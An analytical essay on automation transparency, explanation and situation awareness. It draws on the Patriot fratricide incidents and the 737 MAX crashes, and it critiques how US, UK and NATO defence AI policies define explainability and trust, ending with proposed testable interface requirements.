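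Measures of situation awareness (SA) and explanation fidelity disagree most sharply when an operator accurately remembers a false explanation. Suppose the console displays that a vehicle turned because rubble blocked the bridge, and the experimenter later asks the operator why it turned. If the experimenter scores the answer against the agent's own message, an operator who answers "rubble" gets a perfect SA score. But if the vehicle's learned policy was responding to a shadow, the explanation would fail a fidelity test, and the operator would not expect the vehicle to turn at the next shadow.

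## What accidents with deployed automation show was missing

Unlike experimenters who script an agent's errors, accident investigators start from an unplanned mistake and work back to what a trained crew could have known at the time. They cannot rerun the event with a better display, but they can study decisions made under real danger and time pressure.

Information problems are common in these investigations. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The total does not show what the pilots needed to know, which could have been the automation's mode, its intent, the data it relied on, its known limits or the reason for an output. Identifying the missing information requires a detailed reconstruction of each accident.

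### The Tornado

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots down threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) looks back on both incidents. Its author, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's inquiry into the shootdowns.

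On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the computer matched the Tornado's flight profile to its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery sent a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

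The symbol matched the result of the computation, because the Tornado met the criteria. But those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have been much more specific to the known Iraqi threat. An explanation of the label might have read "Descending towards this battery, no IFF reply", which would have been accurate and probably convincing to a crew trained to trust the system. It could have revealed the error only to an operator who knew that a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder might look the same when coming in to land.

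The crew had not learned enough about such limits. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed misclassified tracks, but that operator training never included this information. The British board found that training had also neglected false alarms.

A good overall record would not have warned the crew either. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, against nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With the two friendly aircraft included,

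mistaken share of engagements = 2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

mistaken engagements per friendly sortie = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000

Mistakes were very rare per flight but made up nearly a fifth of engagements, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, so the only engagement of a target labelled an anti-radiation missile was a mistake. Nobody could have known these figures in March 2003, but a briefing could have covered the test results and the imbalance between friendly and enemy traffic, which an explanation of one label would have left out.

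A better live display could also have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The board thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A display could mark a new classification as provisional, although waiting puts the crew in danger if the missile is real.

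The British board says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to read a short reason and question it, but in ten seconds the crew would have had to rely on their training and whatever was already on the screen.

The Tornado's crew lacked information too. Their IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit may not have displayed. The crew could follow the procedures for flying with a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every failure mode. Such a warning would be the simplest form of status information, and it would have been useful even if it gave no reason for the fault.

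### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until a launcher returned to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

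US Central Command described the error differently. According to its summary, in press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the coordination centre then designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track. On Hawley's account, an explanation of the classification might have described the interference as if it were a real trajectory. The director most needed to know the mode and its consequence, for example "Automatic: will fire when a launcher is ready".

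Hawley does not know whether the director was unaware of the batteries' mode or forgot what it implied. A mode indicator would correct the first mistake, but the second calls for better training or a display that shows the consequence as well as the mode. Even operators who knew both had limited control, because automatic mode gave them few points at which they could influence an engagement. They could still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and attributes the board's view to hindsight.

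The Army later taught trainees to query the system's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. In a test of revised Patriot software, Hawley's team still saw frequent mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. The test crews had not met their training objectives, so the result does not show how properly trained crews would have done with the new software.

### Lion Air flight 610

Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency" in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*. The aircraft's new engines had changed its aerodynamics, and Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS was active during manual flight with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air,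 was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

*Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) describes the original control logic of MCAS, which moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second until it reached a target, then stopped for five seconds. If the measured angle of attack was still too high, MCAS started again, with no limit on the number of repetitions.

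On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was sending false readings. An earlier analysis by Barshi and colleagues follows the flight from the pilots' side:

| Stage | What the automation did | What the pilots experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting off | Issued a stall warning based on the false reading | The captain's control column shook loudly and did not stop |
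| Seconds later | Calculated different values on the left and right | Alerts that the two sides disagreed on airspeed and altitude |
| Flaps up | MCAS moved the stabiliser nose down | A forward pull on the column |
| Flaps partly down again | MCAS stopped | The captain restored the trim |
| Flaps up again | MCAS activated repeatedly, 21 times in all before the handover | The captain corrected each time but did not mention it |
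| First officer takes control | MCAS continued | The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea |

The trim wheels beside the pilots turned whenever the electric motor moved the stabiliser, but the cockpit did not show which system was commanding the motor. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down trim. On the 737 MAX, it stopped trim commanded by the autopilot or the ordinary speed trim system, but not by MCAS. The pilots could not predict what pulling back would do, even though the system always followed its rules.

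The pilots therefore could see neither the active mode nor the data behind it. A message such as "MCAS trimming nose down, left angle-of-attack sensor high" would have been both a live status report and an explanation, and the explanation would have pointed to the faulty sensor. Showing the right sensor's reading beside it would also have given the pilots grounds to doubt the stall warning. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not working.

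Even so, the crew might have missed the message. The stall warning never stopped, and the first officer had trouble finding a checklist, which Barshi and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of stress. The crew also did not know that MCAS existed, so its name on a screen would have meant little without training. Barshi and colleagues add that a display could not have fixed the confusion caused by the control column, which always stopped nose-up trim when pushed forward but only sometimes stopped nose-down trim when pulled back.

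### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aircraft four months before the second crash, which happened on 10 March 2019. Barshi and colleagues write that the crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. False readings from a sensor again caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew could not recover. Knowing about the system was not enough in this emergency, although it might help another crew.

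Once the stabiliser had moved far enough, the pilots could not stop the dive with either the column or the hand-operated trim wheels. Nothing in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was approaching this limit. A display of the remaining margin could have prompted them to act sooner, but information alone could not have restored control after the limit was passed.

Official investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gives one probable cause, the repeated MCAS commands based on false sensor data. The NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included. France's investigation bureau also criticised the report for neglecting crew performance, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). If the two agencies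 are right, better training might have helped more than the Ethiopian finding implies. But mistakes by the crew would not show that the display was adequate, since a good display should help a crew that is already struggling.

Boeing changed the automation itself. It said that MCAS would now activate only with input from both sensors and that pilots could override its maximum command, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Barshi and colleagues add that the new logic allows only one activation. These changes protect a crew even if it never works out what is happening, which a display or manual cannot be relied on to do.

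### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Once investigators know how a flight ended, they can easily see which one of the many facts the crew had to consider would have saved it. Hawley partly answers this objection for Patriot. In a 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on automatic mode, and a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But the original paper was unpublished, and a version came out only in 2005, after the shootdowns. Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, and he considers it very weak at predicting when or how often.

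Accident investigations also usually lack a comparison group, because investigators rarely study crews who had the same poor display and coped. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, does examine the crew of the aircraft's previous flight, including how they handled the cockpit indications and why they continued the flight. They landed safely, but one other crew is not enough to estimate how much a better display would have reduced the risk. The facts of an accident can also be uncertain. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

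In both cases, engineers wrote the rules. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and judge them too broad. If a trained network had classified the Tornado, investigators would have had no such criteria to examine. They might have needed feature attributions to find out which parts of the flight profile produced the label, and they would have had to test the fidelity of those attributions before relying on them.

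## How military programs and policies run the two together

Accident investigators can work out afterwards which fact a crew lacked, but officials who write policy have to ask for the right information in advance, often for systems that nobody has built yet. Defence ministries do this largely with the words "transparent", "explainable", "traceable" and "understandable". Contractors and testers later turn those words into requirements, and a contractor can meet a vague requirement with the wrong kind of information.

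### Four words in three sets of policies

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would cover the reconnaissance vehicles only if they carried weapons. One clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), in notes on the directive for the think tank CNAS, says this clause is new and connects it with the rise of deep learning. Read literally, "explainable by" means that the staff, not the machine, do the explaining. An engineer who could tell an inquiry how a classifier works might satisfy the clause even if the operator's screen showed only labels.

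The directive sets separate requirements for the operator's interface, which must be understandable, for instance by indicating "which actions the system will perform", and must give "transparent feedback on system status". This is close to what human factors researchers mean by transparency. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that the interface meets these requirements and that training covers the limits of the system's autonomy. The word "explainable" does not appear in the list of things they must verify, although the list does include consistency with the department's AI principles.

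"Traceable" comes from those principles, which date from February 2020. There it means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, aided by auditable methods and documentation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, instead uses "traceability" to mean the software engineer's record linking each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it. Machine learning often breaks this link, as JSP 936 acknowledges, because developers train a model to recognise trucks, for example, instead of writing code to do it. An American and a British contractor could therefore both promise a "traceable" classifier and mean different things.

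JSP 936 also defines its other terms in ways that overlap. In one paragraph, understanding comes from "a combination of transparency and explainability". In another, interpretability consists of transparency, explanations of a model's output and measures of uncertainty. A third lists transparency, explainability and interpretability side by side. A supplier could not tell from these paragraphs whether interpretability includes anything beyond transparency, explainability and measures of uncertainty.

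In 2021, NATO included a single principle, "Explainability and Traceability", that requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures.

| | Transparent | Explainable | Traceable | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense | Technology open to staff; status feedback for operators | Staff can explain the technology | Staff understand the technology and its development | Operators can tell which actions are theirs and which are the system's |
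| UK Ministry of Defence | Part of both understanding and interpretability | Often difficult or impossible for a single decision | Requirements linked to code and tests | Each group knows enough for its role |
| NATO | Open to review, among other things | Understandable and transparent | Understandable and transparent | Part of the definition of "explainable" |

By late 2026, the US and UK texts were both due for revision or review. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Because that deadline fell in early September, anyone drafting a contract should check the January 2023 wording against any later text. On the same day as the memorandum, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would also require the Pentagon to update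 the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate version as more specific and its passage as uncertain.

JSP 936 requires a review at least every two years, making one due by November 2026. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence still called it the principal policy framework for AI. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 lists the six principles but doesn't define them again. A separate NATO text applies them to AI-enabled autonomous systems, so the 2021 definition of explainability also covers machines that move.

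### A model's output in place of an agent's plan

Recent proposals for human-autonomy teams still use this vocabulary. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) proposes a framework for teams in which autonomous systems carry out tasks such as reconnaissance and navigation. It aims to "enhance model transparency through Explainable AI (XAI) techniques". Those techniques mostly describe how a model reached an output, but a supervisor also needs to know where the vehicle is going. The framework includes situational awareness, but the paper pairs transparency with trust instead.

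To check whether a console shows the vehicle's plan or only its output, testers can run the mission twice with the same camera image and the same "truck" label. In one run the planned route stays on the road, and in the other it turns into the riverbed. If the screen looks the same in both runs just before the turn, it contains no information about the plan. A heat map alone will always fail this test, because it is calculated without using the route. A display of the current route and destination will pass.

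The UK government's *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024) distinguishes access to a system's workings from the ability to anticipate what it will do. It warns that users who can read a system's source code or inspect its model may still be unable to predict its outputs, because AI agents behave in new ways as they interact with the world and with one another.

### Explanations that come too late

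A news report on DARPA's program blurred the difference between explaining a system after a mission and explaining it during one, and JSP 936 allows the same confusion. It recommends that models explain their output, which exists only once the model has run, and that explainability be applied to user interfaces so that users can understand the system's behaviour. Neither recommendation specifies whether the user needs the explanation within seconds or the next day, so a contractor could supply a tool for browsing past decisions and reasonably claim to have followed both.

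Whether an explanation is useful during a mission can be checked with a stopwatch. The operator can act on it only if

display delay + reading time + time to act ≤ time remaining

Suppose the vehicle will reach the steep bank of the riverbed 20 seconds after it turns. The explanation appears 5 seconds after the turn, the operator takes 12 seconds to read it, and sending a stop command takes another 6 seconds. The total is 23 seconds, so even a perfect explanation would come too late to prevent the descent, though it could still be valuable in the debriefing. The US directive avoids this problem for weapons by referring to actions the system "will perform", since a record of past decisions cannot supply that information.

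A short reason such as "bridge blocked" would pass this test if it were displayed at the turn and read in two seconds, although the National Academies would class it as explanation.

### Evidence for reviewers in place of displays for crews

The only method listed in NATO's explainability principle for making AI understandable is formal review, including verification and validation by NATO or its members. The likely readers of review documents are certifiers and testers, so an application could pass using documents that its crew never sees. NATO puts "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch a system off under a different principle, governability. This separates the operator's needs from the reviewer's, but the governability principle does not specify what the operator should be able to see.

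The US directive's phrase "relevant personnel" has the same weakness, since it could refer to a developer, a lawyer or a gunner. Replacing it with a specific job and decision usually reveals the gap. For example, an accident investigator has to decide whether the rest of the fleet is safe to use, while an operator has to decide whether to stop Vehicle 2. If a contractor submits the same evidence for both, testers can give it to an operator in a simulator and see whether it helps with the decision about Vehicle 2. A report on the training data probably wouldn't help the operator, although the investigator might need it.

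JSP 936 handles the distinction better than the other texts. It requires project teams to identify each group that interacts with the system and analyse those interactions to determine how much understanding the group needs. The analysis could still be superficial, but a team that did it properly would discover that operators and certifiers need different things.

### Satisfaction and trust in place of better decisions

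An explanation can also score well on the wrong measure, such as user satisfaction ratings, which are among DARPA's measures. Maathuis and Cools (2025) use a different proxy in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, which simulates an officer and an AI adviser planning a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The two must jointly judge whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain.

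The simulation assumes a fixed value of 0.75 for the quality of the AI's explanations. A modeller has to assume some value, but this one does not show whether the officer would notice that the adviser had overlooked a hospital's data link. Researchers could test this by planting that omission, giving half of the officers the explanation and counting how many in each group found the mistake. They could also collect satisfaction ratings and report them separately. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue study in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

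Their model is more careful about situation awareness. Updates and displays of intent raise the awareness that the officer and the AI share, while the quality of explanations affects trust. The treatment of trust is less convincing. The model has a variable called "trust calibration", T, which helps determine how quickly the AI gains authority:

change in authority = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

Here S is shared awareness and σ is uncertainty about the environment. At the start, T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35. The last two terms are each 0.0875 and cancel, so the whole initial rise of 0.18 comes from trust.

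But trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's ability, whatever its level. The AI's competence also starts at 0.40, so if the two scales are comparable, the officer's trust is already calibrated. If T rose to 0.80 while competence stayed the same, the officer would be trusting the AI far too much, and the equation would increase the AI's authority faster. Other parts of the model reduce that authority when the officer is overloaded or conditions become volatile, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the definition.

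The equation for trust subtracts a term labelled EQ, apparently for explanation quality, so better explanations would reduce trust. Maathuis and Cools say this term prevents reliance on opaque or poorly justified advice, which would make sense only if EQ measured how bad the explanations were.

Industry has a commercial reason to want trust to rise. *Securing the backbone* (2025), a paper on human-machine teams by the defence contractor Thales, describes trust, transparency and usability as "essential for adoption". Adoption is a reasonable goal only if the system works. JSP 936 treats trust as something both to raise and to calibrate. A passage about allies links greater trust in AI with eliminating "uncertainty and hesitancy" so that decision-makers can move faster. The section on training calls for users to calibrate their trust under different conditions, including edge cases that put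 the team under stress.

Testers can tell these aims apart by making the system less accurate and checking whether operators rely on it less. Suppose "truck" labels are right 95% of the time on open ground and 60% of the time in shade. Operators who accept 92% of the labels on open ground and 90% in shade have hardly adjusted. If adding heat maps raises both acceptance rates to 96%, the maps have increased trust without improving calibration. If acceptance in shade instead fell to 65%, that would be much better evidence that the maps were helping, provided that operators mostly rejected wrong labels.

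### Rewriting one requirement

Suppose a contract for the reconnaissance console includes the requirement "The system shall explain its detections to the operator." The contractor adds a heat map beside every label. At the acceptance test, the classifier labels the shape under the trees "truck" and a heat map appears. The inspector marks the requirement as met because the system has explained a detection to the operator.

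A minute later the vehicle leaves the road. The crew cannot tell where it is going, when it will return or whether to send another vehicle to watch its stretch of road. The contractor has not cheated, because nobody asked for the route, a faithful heat map or evidence that operators with the map reject more false labels.

A better version starts from the operator's task. The thresholds below are only examples, and the real ones should depend on task analysis and how serious each kind of error would be.

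| Task | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the next move | The console displays a new route, destination and range of arrival times 30 seconds before the vehicle leaves its old route | Freeze the simulation and hide the screen; in 90% of probes, operators place each vehicle within 100 metres of where it will be a minute later |
| Correct a bad plan | The console displays the constraint behind the change, and the operator can overrule it | Remove that constraint and rerun the planner; the old route returns in 95% of cases |
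| Judge a label | The console displays the measured error rate for the present conditions and warns of unfamiliar scenes | Compare the displayed rates with results on new images, including objects absent from the training data |
| Reject false labels | Operators supervising three vehicles reject 80% of false "truck" labels and accept 90% of correct ones | Plant false labels during missions, with and without heat maps |
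| Keep watching the vehicles | Reading about a label delays the response to trouble elsewhere by no more than 2 seconds | Send another vehicle towards deep water while a label is on the screen |
| Investigate errors afterwards | The system stores each image, label and model version | An analyst reproduces the label and tests the fidelity of any heat map |

The heat map is now optional. A contractor may keep it on the live screen if it helps operators reject false labels without distracting them, or move it to the analyst's tools if it does not.

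Some of these requirements affect how the vehicle moves as well as what it displays. A vehicle that detects the blocked bridge only on arrival cannot give 30 seconds' notice unless it stops and waits. Waiting could be dangerous under fire, so the buyer would have to decide when the vehicle may move without notice. The test of reasons can also make a true reason look false. If deep mud blocks the road beyond the bridge, clearing the rubble will not bring back the old route, even though the rubble was a genuine reason for the change. Testers should remove such obstacles before they call the displayed reason false.

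The tests also take time. To show with 95% confidence that operators reject more than 80% of false labels, testers need at least 14 independent trials without a miss, because

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

If the operators miss one, the minimum rises to 22 trials. A classifier that is wrong once in a hundred labels would take about 1,400 labels to produce 14 errors, so testers have to plant errors. If they plant too many, operators will become more suspicious than they would be in service. That difference seems to matter, because in the simulator experiments richer displays helped people refuse bad advice mainly when the adviser was often wrong. A realistic test therefore needs long missions in which nearly every label is correct.

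Test schedules may not leave time for long missions with rare errors. A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update to Directive 3000.09 if the revision compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Long missions would be an obvious thing to cut, although shorter tests would provide little evidence of whether crews catch mistakes.

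Policies already support requirements of this kind. JSP 936 requires project teams to identify users' needs and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. The US directive makes two Pentagon offices responsible for turning the AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

### Documented and inferred confusion

The texts document only part of the problem. They show that NATO defines explainability through transparency and review, that JSP 936 uses its terms inconsistently, and that Hagos and colleagues recommend explanation techniques as the way to make models transparent. They also show that the trust variable in Maathuis and Cools's model does not behave as its name suggests.

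None of this shows that a crew has received a heat map when it needed a route because of loose wording. Even where the wording is loose, a contractor's human factors engineers might ask for the route, or operators might complain during trials. Documenting such a case would require a contract, a test report and a fielded display from the same program, and evidence that the missing information affected a decision.

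The evidence that policy language causes harm is much weaker than the evidence that the language is ambiguous. The Patriot and 737 MAX accidents do not show that it causes harm, because they happened before the 2020 principles and nobody had supplied a model explanation in place of a status display.

The evidence also varies among the five confusions. The confusion over trust is the best documented, because both the JSP's passage on allies and the simulation treat more trust as an improvement. The policies mostly leave open the questions of time and audience, which a careful project team could answer correctly. The research proposals show most clearly the confusion over what is being explained and how success is measured, but they are only proposals, so no crew is yet exposed to harm from them.

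### The case for a single broad term

Policy writers have good reasons to use one broad term. JSP 936 applies to object recognition, autonomous vehicles, logistics planning and language models for human resources. A rule that every AI system must display its next move would make no sense for a program that sorts job applications. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a page from a teaching tool on military ethics, presents "understanding" as a principle for developers, operators and decision-makers. The principle includes training suited to each context, which a requirement for explainable models would leave out.

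A broad term also leaves room for systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain. JSP 936 states that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions in terms people understand, and it gives more weight to testing and to knowledge of the system's overall risk. A strict rule that every output needs an explanation might exclude a well-tested classifier, or encourage its developer to supply plausible explanations that don't reflect how it works. Under the broader principle, the developer could report measured error rates instead.

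A broad definition also makes it easier for governments to agree. NATO intended its principles as a common baseline for allies, some of which already had their own. Negotiators can agree that AI should be understandable long before they agree on what an interface should display. Narrow definitions also become outdated sooner. A language model that writes its reasons before it acts already blurs the distinction between displaying a plan and explaining an output, so a policy built on that distinction might soon need rewriting.

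These arguments justify broad wording in a principle, but not in a contract. Someone still has to decide who needs to understand what, by when and for which decision. JSP 936 assigns much of that work to project teams and directs those developing military equipment to the ministry's existing process for human factors. According to a footnote, this process and its associated standard do not specifically address AI.
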